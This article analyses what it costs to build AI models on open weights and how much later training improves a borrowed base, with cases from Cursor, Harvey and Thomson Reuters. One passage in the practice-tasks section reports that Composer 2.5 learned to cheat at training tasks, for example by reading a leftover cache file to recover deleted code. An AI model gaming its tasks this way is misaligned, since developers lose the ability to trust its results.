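DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, probably the most famous in AI, is correct for one training run but can mislead people about the cost of the model. The V3 report gave a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, the same run would cost about $7.6 million.

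The total covered pretraining, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excluded salaries, and it priced the chips at a rental rate, which doesn't show what it costs to buy and run a cluster. Many people nevertheless repeated the figure as the cost of building the model, especially after R1 came out in January 2025.

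That September, the company published a similar figure for R1 itself, $294,000, which covered turning V3 into a reasoning model but not the cost of developing V3. Epoch AI thinks R1 was efficient but considers many claims about its cheapness overstated. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much.

Any lab that builds on downloaded weights can honestly report a cost like the $294,000, because the earlier training is in someone else's accounts. Thomson Reuters' final run, for example, made up about 1% of the whole development cost.

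### Experiments and failed runs

Experiments are usually the largest cost missing from such figures. Epoch AI regards research costs as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. Patel cited $5 billion to $6 billion a year for OpenAI's experiments, roughly 400 times the cost of pretraining Kimi K2.5.

If Moonshot, like MiniMax and Zhipu, spends much more on experiments than on final training runs, the $13 million is less than half of what Kimi K2.5 cost to develop.

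*Kimi K2* gives one example of where the rest goes. Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that helps a model learn more from each token. When the team tried it on a model with 9 billion active parameters, some values inside the model quickly rose above 1,000, which often makes training unstable. The team had to invent a way to limit these values before it could risk a full-sized run.

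It also tested how many experts to build in. Experts are sections of the network, and the model picks a few of them for each token. A design with 48 times as many experts as it used at once needed 1.69 times less compute to reach the same loss than one with 8 times as many. Moonshot decided against doubling the number of attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. In a separate set of tests, doubling them improved the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and it would have raised the compute needed to run the model on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

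The largest of the attention-head tests used 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 720 GPU-hours. It would cost around $2,000 today.

A university group can easily afford a single small experiment. Spending grows because labs run many of them, then repeat the promising ones at larger scale to see whether the results hold. A full-sized run can also go wrong. For example, a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in error, can force a team to return to an earlier checkpoint. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without one. If Moonshot had lost the first half of that run, repeating that half would cost more than $3 million at current prices.

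A lab that downloads Kimi K2.5 benefits from all this without paying for the failures, but it also inherits Moonshot's choices. It can train the weights further, but changing the number of experts or attention heads would be a much larger job and might undo much of the original training.

Open weights also make a new lab's experiments cheaper. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor tested its recipe for continued pretraining on a small Qwen model, with about 3 billion active parameters, at three levels of compute before committing to it. Processing each token took roughly a tenth of the compute it would have taken on Kimi K2.5. Without an open model of that size, Cursor would have had to train one first or run its tests on a much larger one.

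### Practice tasks

Developers can collect much of their pretraining text, but somebody usually has to make the tasks for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that a working copy of a website, used to train agents to use a browser, often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, nearly half the estimated cost of Kimi K2.5's pretraining. OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

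Coding tasks are cheaper because many can be made from work that programmers have already published. The SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed changes to public code and kept the 21,336 that it could turn into tasks with reliable automatic tests. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. A small lab could assemble a similar collection, and Prime Intellect offers open collections. But everyone has access to the same public code, so private code is valuable for this purpose. SemiAnalysis believes companies have bought defunct start-ups to get it.

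In fields such as medicine and law, labs pay experts to write the tasks and grade the answers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Surge, one supplier of these experts, has annual revenue close to $1 billion. A new lab with enough money may still be unable to buy practice environments, because most of the companies that build them sell them under exclusive contracts.

A stronger starting model can even make this work more expensive. During reinforcement learning, Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep finding harder ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to restore it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 learned to cheat at some of these tasks, in one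 case by working out the format of a leftover cache file to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch such tricks, a cost that remains even when a lab downloads its base model.

Cursor already had a popular product, a big advantage that most new labs lack. According to SemiAnalysis, user data lets companies like Cursor train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Cursor has also trained Composer directly on real user interactions, sometimes releasing an improved version several times a day.

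### People, hosting and licences

Salaries can match the price of pretraining. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, three dozen people, the most that Thomson Reuters used, would cost $12.6 million a year, almost what it would cost to train Kimi K2.5 again. A lab that downloads a base model doesn't need a pretraining team, but it still needs people who understand large-scale training well enough to change a trillion-parameter model without damaging it.

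Hosting costs start low and grow with use. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, noted that the model's files take up 595 gigabytes and expected that one person could run it on two $10,000 Macs. A company would more likely rent servers. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, just enough for the weights and a little working space. It would cost about $190,000 a year at $2.74 an hour per GPU, and a busy product needs many such servers.

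Reinforcement learning also requires machines to run the model, since the model has to write the attempts it learns from. Cursor paid the hosting company Fireworks AI for this part of the work and kept spare machines running in case others failed. The production training job for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four.

The weights have mostly been free. Kimi K2.5's licence requires only that a product display the model's name once it passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under Kimi K3's stricter terms, a lab that sells access to its own version of the model may have to pay for the weights.

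### Frontier budgets and the money that new labs raise

Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the estimates above imply about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost around $900 million in rented H100 time. Cursor couldn't have funded this the way it funded Composer 2. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

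The new model will use Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre with as much computing power as a million H100s. Renting that many H100s for a year would cost $24 billion. At 35% of its theoretical speed, Colossus 2 could repeat all of Kimi K2.5's pretraining in about five hours. No company would run a single job across the whole site that smoothly, but the comparison gives some idea of how small the pretraining that comes free with Kimi K2.5 is relative to a frontier lab's resources.

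New labs raise large sums by ordinary standards, but not enough to rent a million H100s for long. Periodic Labs' first $300 million would pay for four and a half days, and the $3 billion raised by Safe Superintelligence would pay for about six weeks. The leading companies can also increase their spending out of revenue, which would make it hard for a start-up that depends on funding rounds to keep up. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in roughly one quarter, according to SemiAnalysis.

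Periodic could pay to pretrain a model like Kimi K2.5 more than twenty times over. For a lab with hundreds of millions of dollars, downloading the weights mainly saves time and avoids the risk of a failed run. It matters much more to a university group or a start-up with $5 million, which couldn't otherwise work with a model of this size.

### How much of the bill disappears

Downloading a base model removes the cost of the pretraining run, its data, and the experiments and failures that came before it. It also reduces the cost of research on later training, and somewhat reduces staff costs, because the lab has a good model to experiment on from the first day. The lab still pays in full for its own trials and practice tasks, and for serving its users.

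Chinese labs have often done little further training. SemiAnalysis estimated in January that the Qwen team's post-training used about 5% as much compute as its pretraining. The table applies that ratio to Kimi K2.5 and compares it with Cursor's models, assuming the same H100 speed and price for all of them.

| Further training | Compute for it (FLOP) | Approximate rental cost | Share of total compute that Kimi K2.5 supplies |
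|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pretraining, as at Qwen | 3 × 10^23 | $0.7 million | 95% |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | $40 million | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.5 × 10^25 | $76 million | 15% |
| A project the size of Cursor's next model | 4 × 10^26 | $900 million | 1.5% |

At the top of the table, starting from free weights cuts the cost of a project from about $14 million to less than $1 million, excluding salaries and experiments. This is the strongest evidence in the cost records that a useful model has become cheaper to make. At the bottom, starting from Kimi K2.5 would save a lab 1.5% of its compute and commit it to an architecture that Moonshot chose in 2025. A lab with a budget that large could sensibly train from scratch instead.

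## Training experiments: how far a borrowed base can be improved

Cursor spent roughly three times as much improving Kimi K2.5 as repeating the model's pretraining would have cost. Experiments in which researchers change one stage of training and keep the others fixed are the easiest way to judge what such work can achieve.

### How much the starting model matters

Cursor tested its continued-pretraining recipe on a small Qwen model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of compute, then put each through the same short round of supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, versions with a lower loss on Cursor's own code after fine-tuning also earned a higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

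Three versions of one model are a very small sample, but *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds the same pattern more broadly. Pretraining loss strongly predicts a model's performance after reinforcement learning, and the relationship becomes more regular with longer reinforcement learning. Loss predicts the same models' performance just before that stage less strongly.

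More reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make up for a weak base model. A lab can lower the model's loss through continued pretraining, but usually only in the field it trains on. In other fields, the lab depends on what the upstream developer did.

Cursor compared three candidates for Composer 2's base model: Kimi K2.5, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It ignored their scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes agent behaviour so much that these scores are a poor guide to the final result. Instead, it tested their coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how well they kept track of a file through many edits. Kimi K2.5 had the best knowledge score, 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two tests, and its total loss on Cursor's code was 15% lower than Kimi K2.5's.

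Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Judging by the small Qwen experiment alone, DeepSeek V3.2 might have been the better choice. Nobody knows how DeepSeek V3.2 would have turned out after training, because finding out would have meant paying for most of the project twice.

Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5 by a large but uneven margin. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, close to the 63.9% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% there with Cursor's tools but 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests, so some of the apparent gain probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. That kind of gain is very useful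 to a company with a coding product, but much less so to a lab that wants a generally more capable model.

### Average success and best-of-K

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If the second view is right, the base model's developer has already set the limit on what a new lab can achieve through reinforcement learning.

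Most of the argument turns on two measures. Average success, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. Best-of-K, or pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its average success rate is 10%, but with 64 attempts per problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate rises to 54%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 60%. Users would much prefer the second model despite the four problems it can no longer solve.

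### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, coding and problems involving images. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

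In one of the paper's own training runs, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling. Six popular algorithms gave similar results, so a poor choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain this.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, since a program has to pass every test.

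Later work supports their view for short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. It reports that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. However, it also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

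An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how small the change can be. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, reinforcement learning raised the average success of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet average success rose to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was alone enough to raise average success to 13.2%.

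The original model could evidently carry out most of the steps already. But the 4% of tokens had a large effect, because each one influenced everything the model wrote after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Using the original model's most probable token at the same points gave only 14.7%, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce the benefit either. Reinforcement learning had produced good choices that were difficult to find in other ways. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so better average results don't seem to require a loss of range.

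### When it adds something new

Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves. In the usual algorithm, the model attempts a problem several times, and the attempts that did better than the others are reinforced. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a success. When every attempt fails, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

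Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this with partial credit. They adapted an old Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots, and gave it a new programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every problem in one family of puzzles, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed until it very occasionally solved a whole puzzle. From then on, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

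This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a small model something its base could not do. But the method depends on a source of partial credit, such as test cases in programming, and a researcher testing an idea about general AI often has nothing similar. Sun and colleagues also found that trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of familiar problems but still struggled when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

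The two sides may mostly have studied different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. When they instead applied reinforcement learning to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, the model began to solve problems that had been out of reach, including some with up to 20 operations.

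Reinforcement learning still needed some earlier exposure to build on. It could not extend the same kind of arithmetic to a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, if that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough. A downstream developer may therefore need only a very small amount of relevant pretraining data, but most upstream developers don't disclose what their models were trained on. Continued pretraining can help supply missing exposure. With the same total compute, adding this stage before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which supports Cursor's decision to do both.

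Work on real language models suggests another reason for the conflicting results, which is that a single best-of-K score can hide progress on hard problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or a mixture. Training on the mixture reduced success within 128 attempts on all three mathematics tests. Training only on hard problems raised it slightly on two of them, from 68.8% to 69.9% on one. With longer training, the model solved more and more of the problems the original model had failed, but it stopped solving some of the easy ones, and its overall score fell.

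Cursor's result differs from the pessimistic ones. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows average success and best-of-K rising together throughout reinforcement learning, both on Cursor's benchmark and on a separate set of tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found something similar for models that use tools, with the trained agent's lead over its base growing as both got more attempts. They suggest that an agent can combine several rounds of action in ways that the base model doesn't find by trying again. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that such interaction might overcome the limit.

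The Composer result is the most relevant one for a new lab, but it is hard to interpret. In the pessimistic studies, trained models also outperformed their bases at small K, so a rising best-of-K is strong evidence of new ability only when K is large. Researchers have not reached agreement, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on agents, still describes the limits of the base model as "largely unbreached".

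Reinforcement learning can probably extend a borrowed model's abilities, given suitable tasks and enough training, but it works far more easily on tasks the model can already sometimes do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models that solve more problems within k attempts before reinforcement learning generally solve more within k attempts after it. Before committing to a base, a lab can measure this cheaply by having each candidate attempt the lab's own tasks many times.

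### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation avoids the problem of finding a first success because the teacher model supplies worked solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts tested, unlike the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected 181 school-level competition problems that at least one open model of up to 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Four models trained with reinforcement learning could solve between 5% and 21% of the problems their starting models had missed, while two distilled models could solve 59% and 66%. The difference is large, but the comparison favors distillation, because the four reinforcement learning models had started from models already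 distilled from R1, while the other two had started from plain base checkpoints and had much more to gain.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's. MATH consists of competition problems that are generally easier than AIME's, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
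| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH scores alone overstate how much of R1's ability the smaller models kept. The 7B model scored about 95% as high as R1 on MATH, but only about 70% as high on the other two tests. The smallest model also did fairly well on MATH, but on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it scored only about nine points above random guessing.

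Estimates of how much compute distillation saves depend on the test in the same way. Epoch AI's comparison implies a severalfold saving on GPQA but a saving of several orders of magnitude on MATH. Knowledge seems harder to transfer than a style of reasoning. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall. Yet people comparing answers preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A lab that judged its distilled model by user preferences or a few mathematics tests could easily overestimate it.

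Researchers encountered a cruder version of this problem in 2023, when several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's tone and often impressed human raters, but remained much weaker than ChatGPT on facts and reasoning. Models learn considerably more from long worked solutions than they did from those short answers, and the dataset doesn't need to be enormous. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens, several thousand times fewer than Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.5.

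Distillation is therefore probably the cheapest way to get a useful model. However, it needs a teacher that already has the ability being taught, so a lab cannot advance the frontier through distillation alone.

### What a lab cannot easily change

Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a language model very little. A simple linear approximation around the original weights reproduced the trained models almost exactly. The approximation failed badly for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which changes a model much more. This may be one reason distillation, usually a form of supervised fine-tuning, can improve a model more than reinforcement learning can.

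Pretraining can also make later learning slower. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained networks on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Networks pretrained on more unbalanced data needed more reinforcement learning to learn the rare digits. Reinforcement learning also reduced the pretrained networks' range, but not that of a network starting from random weights. A digit classifier is very different from a language model, and lower pretraining loss still predicts better results after reinforcement learning. Heavy pretraining is most likely to hinder a lab that wants something very unlike the original data, as a lab with an unusual idea about general AI may well do.

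Training a model in one field can make it worse in others, as the drop in the Thomson Reuters model's coding score showed. A lab that borrows a base model rarely has the original training data, which would help to prevent this. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

The upstream developer also chooses the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before pretraining begins. The K2 Team designed *K2-V2*'s tokenizer to represent English and Arabic efficiently. A lab building a Thai assistant on that model would probably need more tokens for each sentence and pay more to process it. If the lab changed the tokenizer, it would have to teach the model what the new tokens stand for, which can take a lot of further training.

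A borrowed architecture also brings engineering problems. During reinforcement learning, tiny numerical differences between the system that generated Composer 2's attempts and the one that trained on them could cause the same token to be sent to different experts in each. The probabilities used in training would then be slightly wrong. Cursor had to record the experts used during generation and reuse nearly all of them in training.

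### Missing base checkpoints

Not every open-weight release includes a true base checkpoint. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert writes that fewer and fewer open developers publish the version from before the main reasoning training. A lab that starts from the later version skips some expensive work, but its model may give less varied answers. In a study by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, a Qwen model's 16 answers to the same problem began in 15.6 different ways on average before reinforcement learning and 3.2 afterwards. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to choose between, so this loss of variety could make the next round of training harder.

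Lambert sees a larger change behind this: turning a base model into a general agent is becoming as opaque as large-scale pretraining became a few years ago. He suggests that people may eventually divide training into pretraining, reasoning training, and lighter post-training that adapts the finished agent to a particular job. Many companies already do only the last, fine-tuning models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash for their own tasks.

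If Lambert is right, part of the argument for cheap entry is weaker. Founders who say the interesting work now comes after pretraining often mean the stage that is becoming secret and expensive. A lab could still download the result of that stage and make a good product from it, but it would learn less about how to produce a better general agent and would have to pay to work out much of the method itself.

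### From small models to the frontier

Free weights have made this kind of research cheaper. Nearly all the experiments on real language models described here used Qwen models, and many of the researchers work at universities that could not have pretrained so many models themselves. Even so, computing power limited what they could test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips and left out larger models because they lacked the resources.

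The results are much less certain to hold for models the size of Kimi K2.5. The clearest evidence that a base limits what later training can achieve comes from models with 20 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth of Kimi K2.5's total. The longest run by Nguyen and colleagues lasted 2,048 steps, and Cursor's further training was much larger. Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond its base's abilities, and no university group can easily test that on a trillion-parameter model. Cursor can, but a company training a product has little reason to pay for the control runs that would show which part of its method worked.

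Even a clear success in these experiments would not show that the same training works at the frontier. To be sure of the answers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, two OpenAI models, could answer correctly within two attempts. A small model that learns to solve them has gone beyond its base, but only on problems that stronger models could already solve. A lab trying to surpass those stronger models has no better model to copy and often no verified answers to train on.

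## Labs that started from open weights, and how close to the frontier they came

Between October 2025 and July 2026, Cursor released a coding model without saying what it was built on, released two more built on Kimi K2.5, and then helped train a model from scratch. Few companies have tried so many of the options open to a new lab, so Cursor's history is a good guide to how close to the frontier a lab can get by starting from open weights.

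### Cursor's four models

Cursor introduced Composer 1 on 29 October 2025 as a coding model specialised by reinforcement learning and four times as fast as models of similar intelligence. Cursor did not say in the announcement whether it had pretrained the model. When a Hacker News user asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush answered only that the company's "primary focus" was reinforcement learning. The scores were also hard to check, because Cursor tested the model on an internal benchmark, grouped competing models into classes, and published only the best result in each class.

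The public learned from outsiders which model Composer 2 was built on. Moonshot responded to their reports in a message on 20 March 2026, reproduced by Willison (2026). The Composer 2 technical report then named the base model as Kimi K2.5 and explained the choice. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it named the base model in its launch post.

Composer 2.5 also shows that a company can add substantial training methods of its own to someone else's weights. A single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one reward at the end does little to identify which step went wrong. Cursor therefore also trained the model on individual mistakes. If the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point listing the available tools. The hint changed the probabilities the model gave to its next tokens, and Cursor trained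 the model to produce those changed probabilities without the hint.

In Cursor's own tests, Composer 2.5 came very close to the best closed models on sale. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it scored 63.2% on CursorBench, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings. It beat both models at their default settings, where they scored 61.6% and 59.2%. On independent coding tests it came third, behind the same two models. Its fast version cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at full effort. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, about six points more than Composer 2.

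Cursor agreed in April to work with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in June Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described the model they were training from scratch. It had 1.5 trillion parameters, was being trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and would handle general work as well as code, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* puts the compute at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. That same week, SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor, and Cursor (2026) reported on 14 August that the $60 billion purchase was complete.

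The model almost certainly shipped as Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Truell had promised a release within weeks, and Grok 4.5 has the same number of parameters, 1.5 trillion. Cursor called it "the first we've built for more than software engineering", in a post quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August.

Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and independent results mostly support this. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave it 54 points on its general index. This placed it fourth, behind Claude Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55), and ahead of every open-weight model at the time. As a coding agent, it matched GPT-5.5 and cost about $2.50 a task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. It had more factual knowledge than Grok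 4.3 but a higher hallucination rate, at 54% compared with 25%.

Some of Grok 4.5's coding scores depend on who ran the test. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that it scored 62% on the version of DeepSWE that the provider ran, but 53% on a neutral version, where Fable 5 scored 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% and Fable 5 scored 80.4%. The joint model is therefore in the leading group, but behind Fable 5 on both tests.

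It is hard to say how much Cursor's time with Kimi K2.5 contributed to this. The company brought data from its product, practice tasks, and experience of very large reinforcement learning runs, all built up while it was using other people's weights. But SpaceXAI had been pretraining Grok models for years, Grok 4.5 was three times the size of its predecessor, and the compute came from SpaceX. I would guess that open weights helped Cursor mainly by letting it quickly become good enough at post-training to be worth buying.

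### Harvey and its two legal models

Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, once had its own fine-tuned legal model. It scrapped the model after Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all beat it on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. General models had improved faster than one company could improve a specialized model. Harvey went back to routing its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

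In August 2026 Harvey tried again with Tenet, which starts from Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that Harvey has used a Chinese base to depend less on OpenAI, one of its investors.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training in unusual detail. Harvey used about 1,750 tasks. Each gives the model a short request, like one from a law firm partner, and a folder of documents with the legal issues scattered across them. Another model, Kimi K2.6, grades the work against about 50 criteria written by experts. Harvey trained the model with LoRA, a cheaper technique that trains small matrices added to the network and leaves K3's original weights unchanged.

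Harvey's work on Tenet used about 150 B300 chips over two months, which would cost a little over $2 million at late November rental prices. But Moonshot published the K3 weights only 24 days before Harvey announced Tenet on 20 August. Harvey or its training partner, Fireworks AI, may have had the weights early, or the two months may include work on other models. If they did have early access, a new lab without such a partner could not have moved as fast.

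Tenet's main result comes from Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks held back from training, nearly double Kimi K3's 10.8%, according to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. On a second set of contract tasks, where Harvey claims first place, the gain was two percentage points, or one extra task out of 50.

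The choice of test software and grader can affect a model's pass rate more than the training did. Artificial Analysis, using its own software and a different grader, found that unmodified Kimi K3 passed 26.7% of tasks in its version of the benchmark, according to Moonshot AI. Fable 5 passed 14.2%. K3 therefore has two published pass rates, 10.8% and 26.7%, which differ by more than Tenet's total gain. Harvey found a similar but smaller effect on an outside test of corporate law, where K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% just from running in Harvey's software.

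Some of the outside checks are reassuring. Mercor, which supplies expert data and also worked with Harvey on training, ran one of its own tests on 100 private tasks that Harvey never saw. Tenet also improved on agent benchmarks that were absent from its training. On the hard part of a professional reasoning test, though, its score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which Harvey says is not statistically significant. Harvey seems to have trained K3 to do legal assignments more completely, which is valuable for a law firm, without making it much better at legal reasoning.

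Tenet remains a research preview, and Harvey says it needs more compute to bring the work into its product. Harvey has also used more than one base model. It trained a GLM-5.2 model to direct document review in company mergers, which raised the share of criteria met from 46.1% to 60.1%, and it trained a small Qwen model to remember a firm's past work.

### Thomson Reuters and the changing base

The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Thomson Reuters started from Alibaba's Qwen model, which its press release described only as "a strong open-source foundation". The company's engineers first changed the model's political and ethical leanings, then continued pretraining, and finished with preference training and reinforcement learning. Unlike Harvey, Thomson Reuters updated all the weights.

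The finished model, Thomson, averaged 5.5 points more than Qwen over 24 tests. Based on the scores that Chen and colleagues published for each test, just over half of this gain came from two tests. Thomson scored 97.3% on political neutrality and 75.3% on long documents, while Qwen scored 51.5% and 53.0%. Without the neutrality test, Thomson averages 77.7%, Opus 4.8 averages 79.4%, and Kimi K3 with no further training averages 77.6%.

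So by the time Thomson was ready, a lab could have downloaded K3, a newer model that did about as well on the other 23 tests. K3 is roughly seven times as large as Thomson and costs more to run, which is a good reason to prefer Thomson for a high-volume product. The difference in size and cost is weaker evidence that further training had improved Thomson faster than open models in general were improving.

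Thomson Reuters changed its starting model close to half a dozen times during the project, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM Trained on Westlaw* (2026), and designed its training process so that it could repeat the work on a new base. The project's leader, Jonathan Schwarz, told LawNext that the "model factory" mattered more than the individual model.

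Chen and colleagues argue that a lab can start from Alibaba's weights and still be independent, because each new generation can start from the lab's own previous checkpoint, and after a few generations the original download hardly matters. That could happen, but Thomson Reuters's choices so far make the argument harder to accept. A lab that keeps building on its own checkpoint gives up the improvements in everyone else's new releases, and Thomson Reuters has chosen those improvements each time. It is independent in the sense that it can change suppliers, which is useful as long as there are several good ones.

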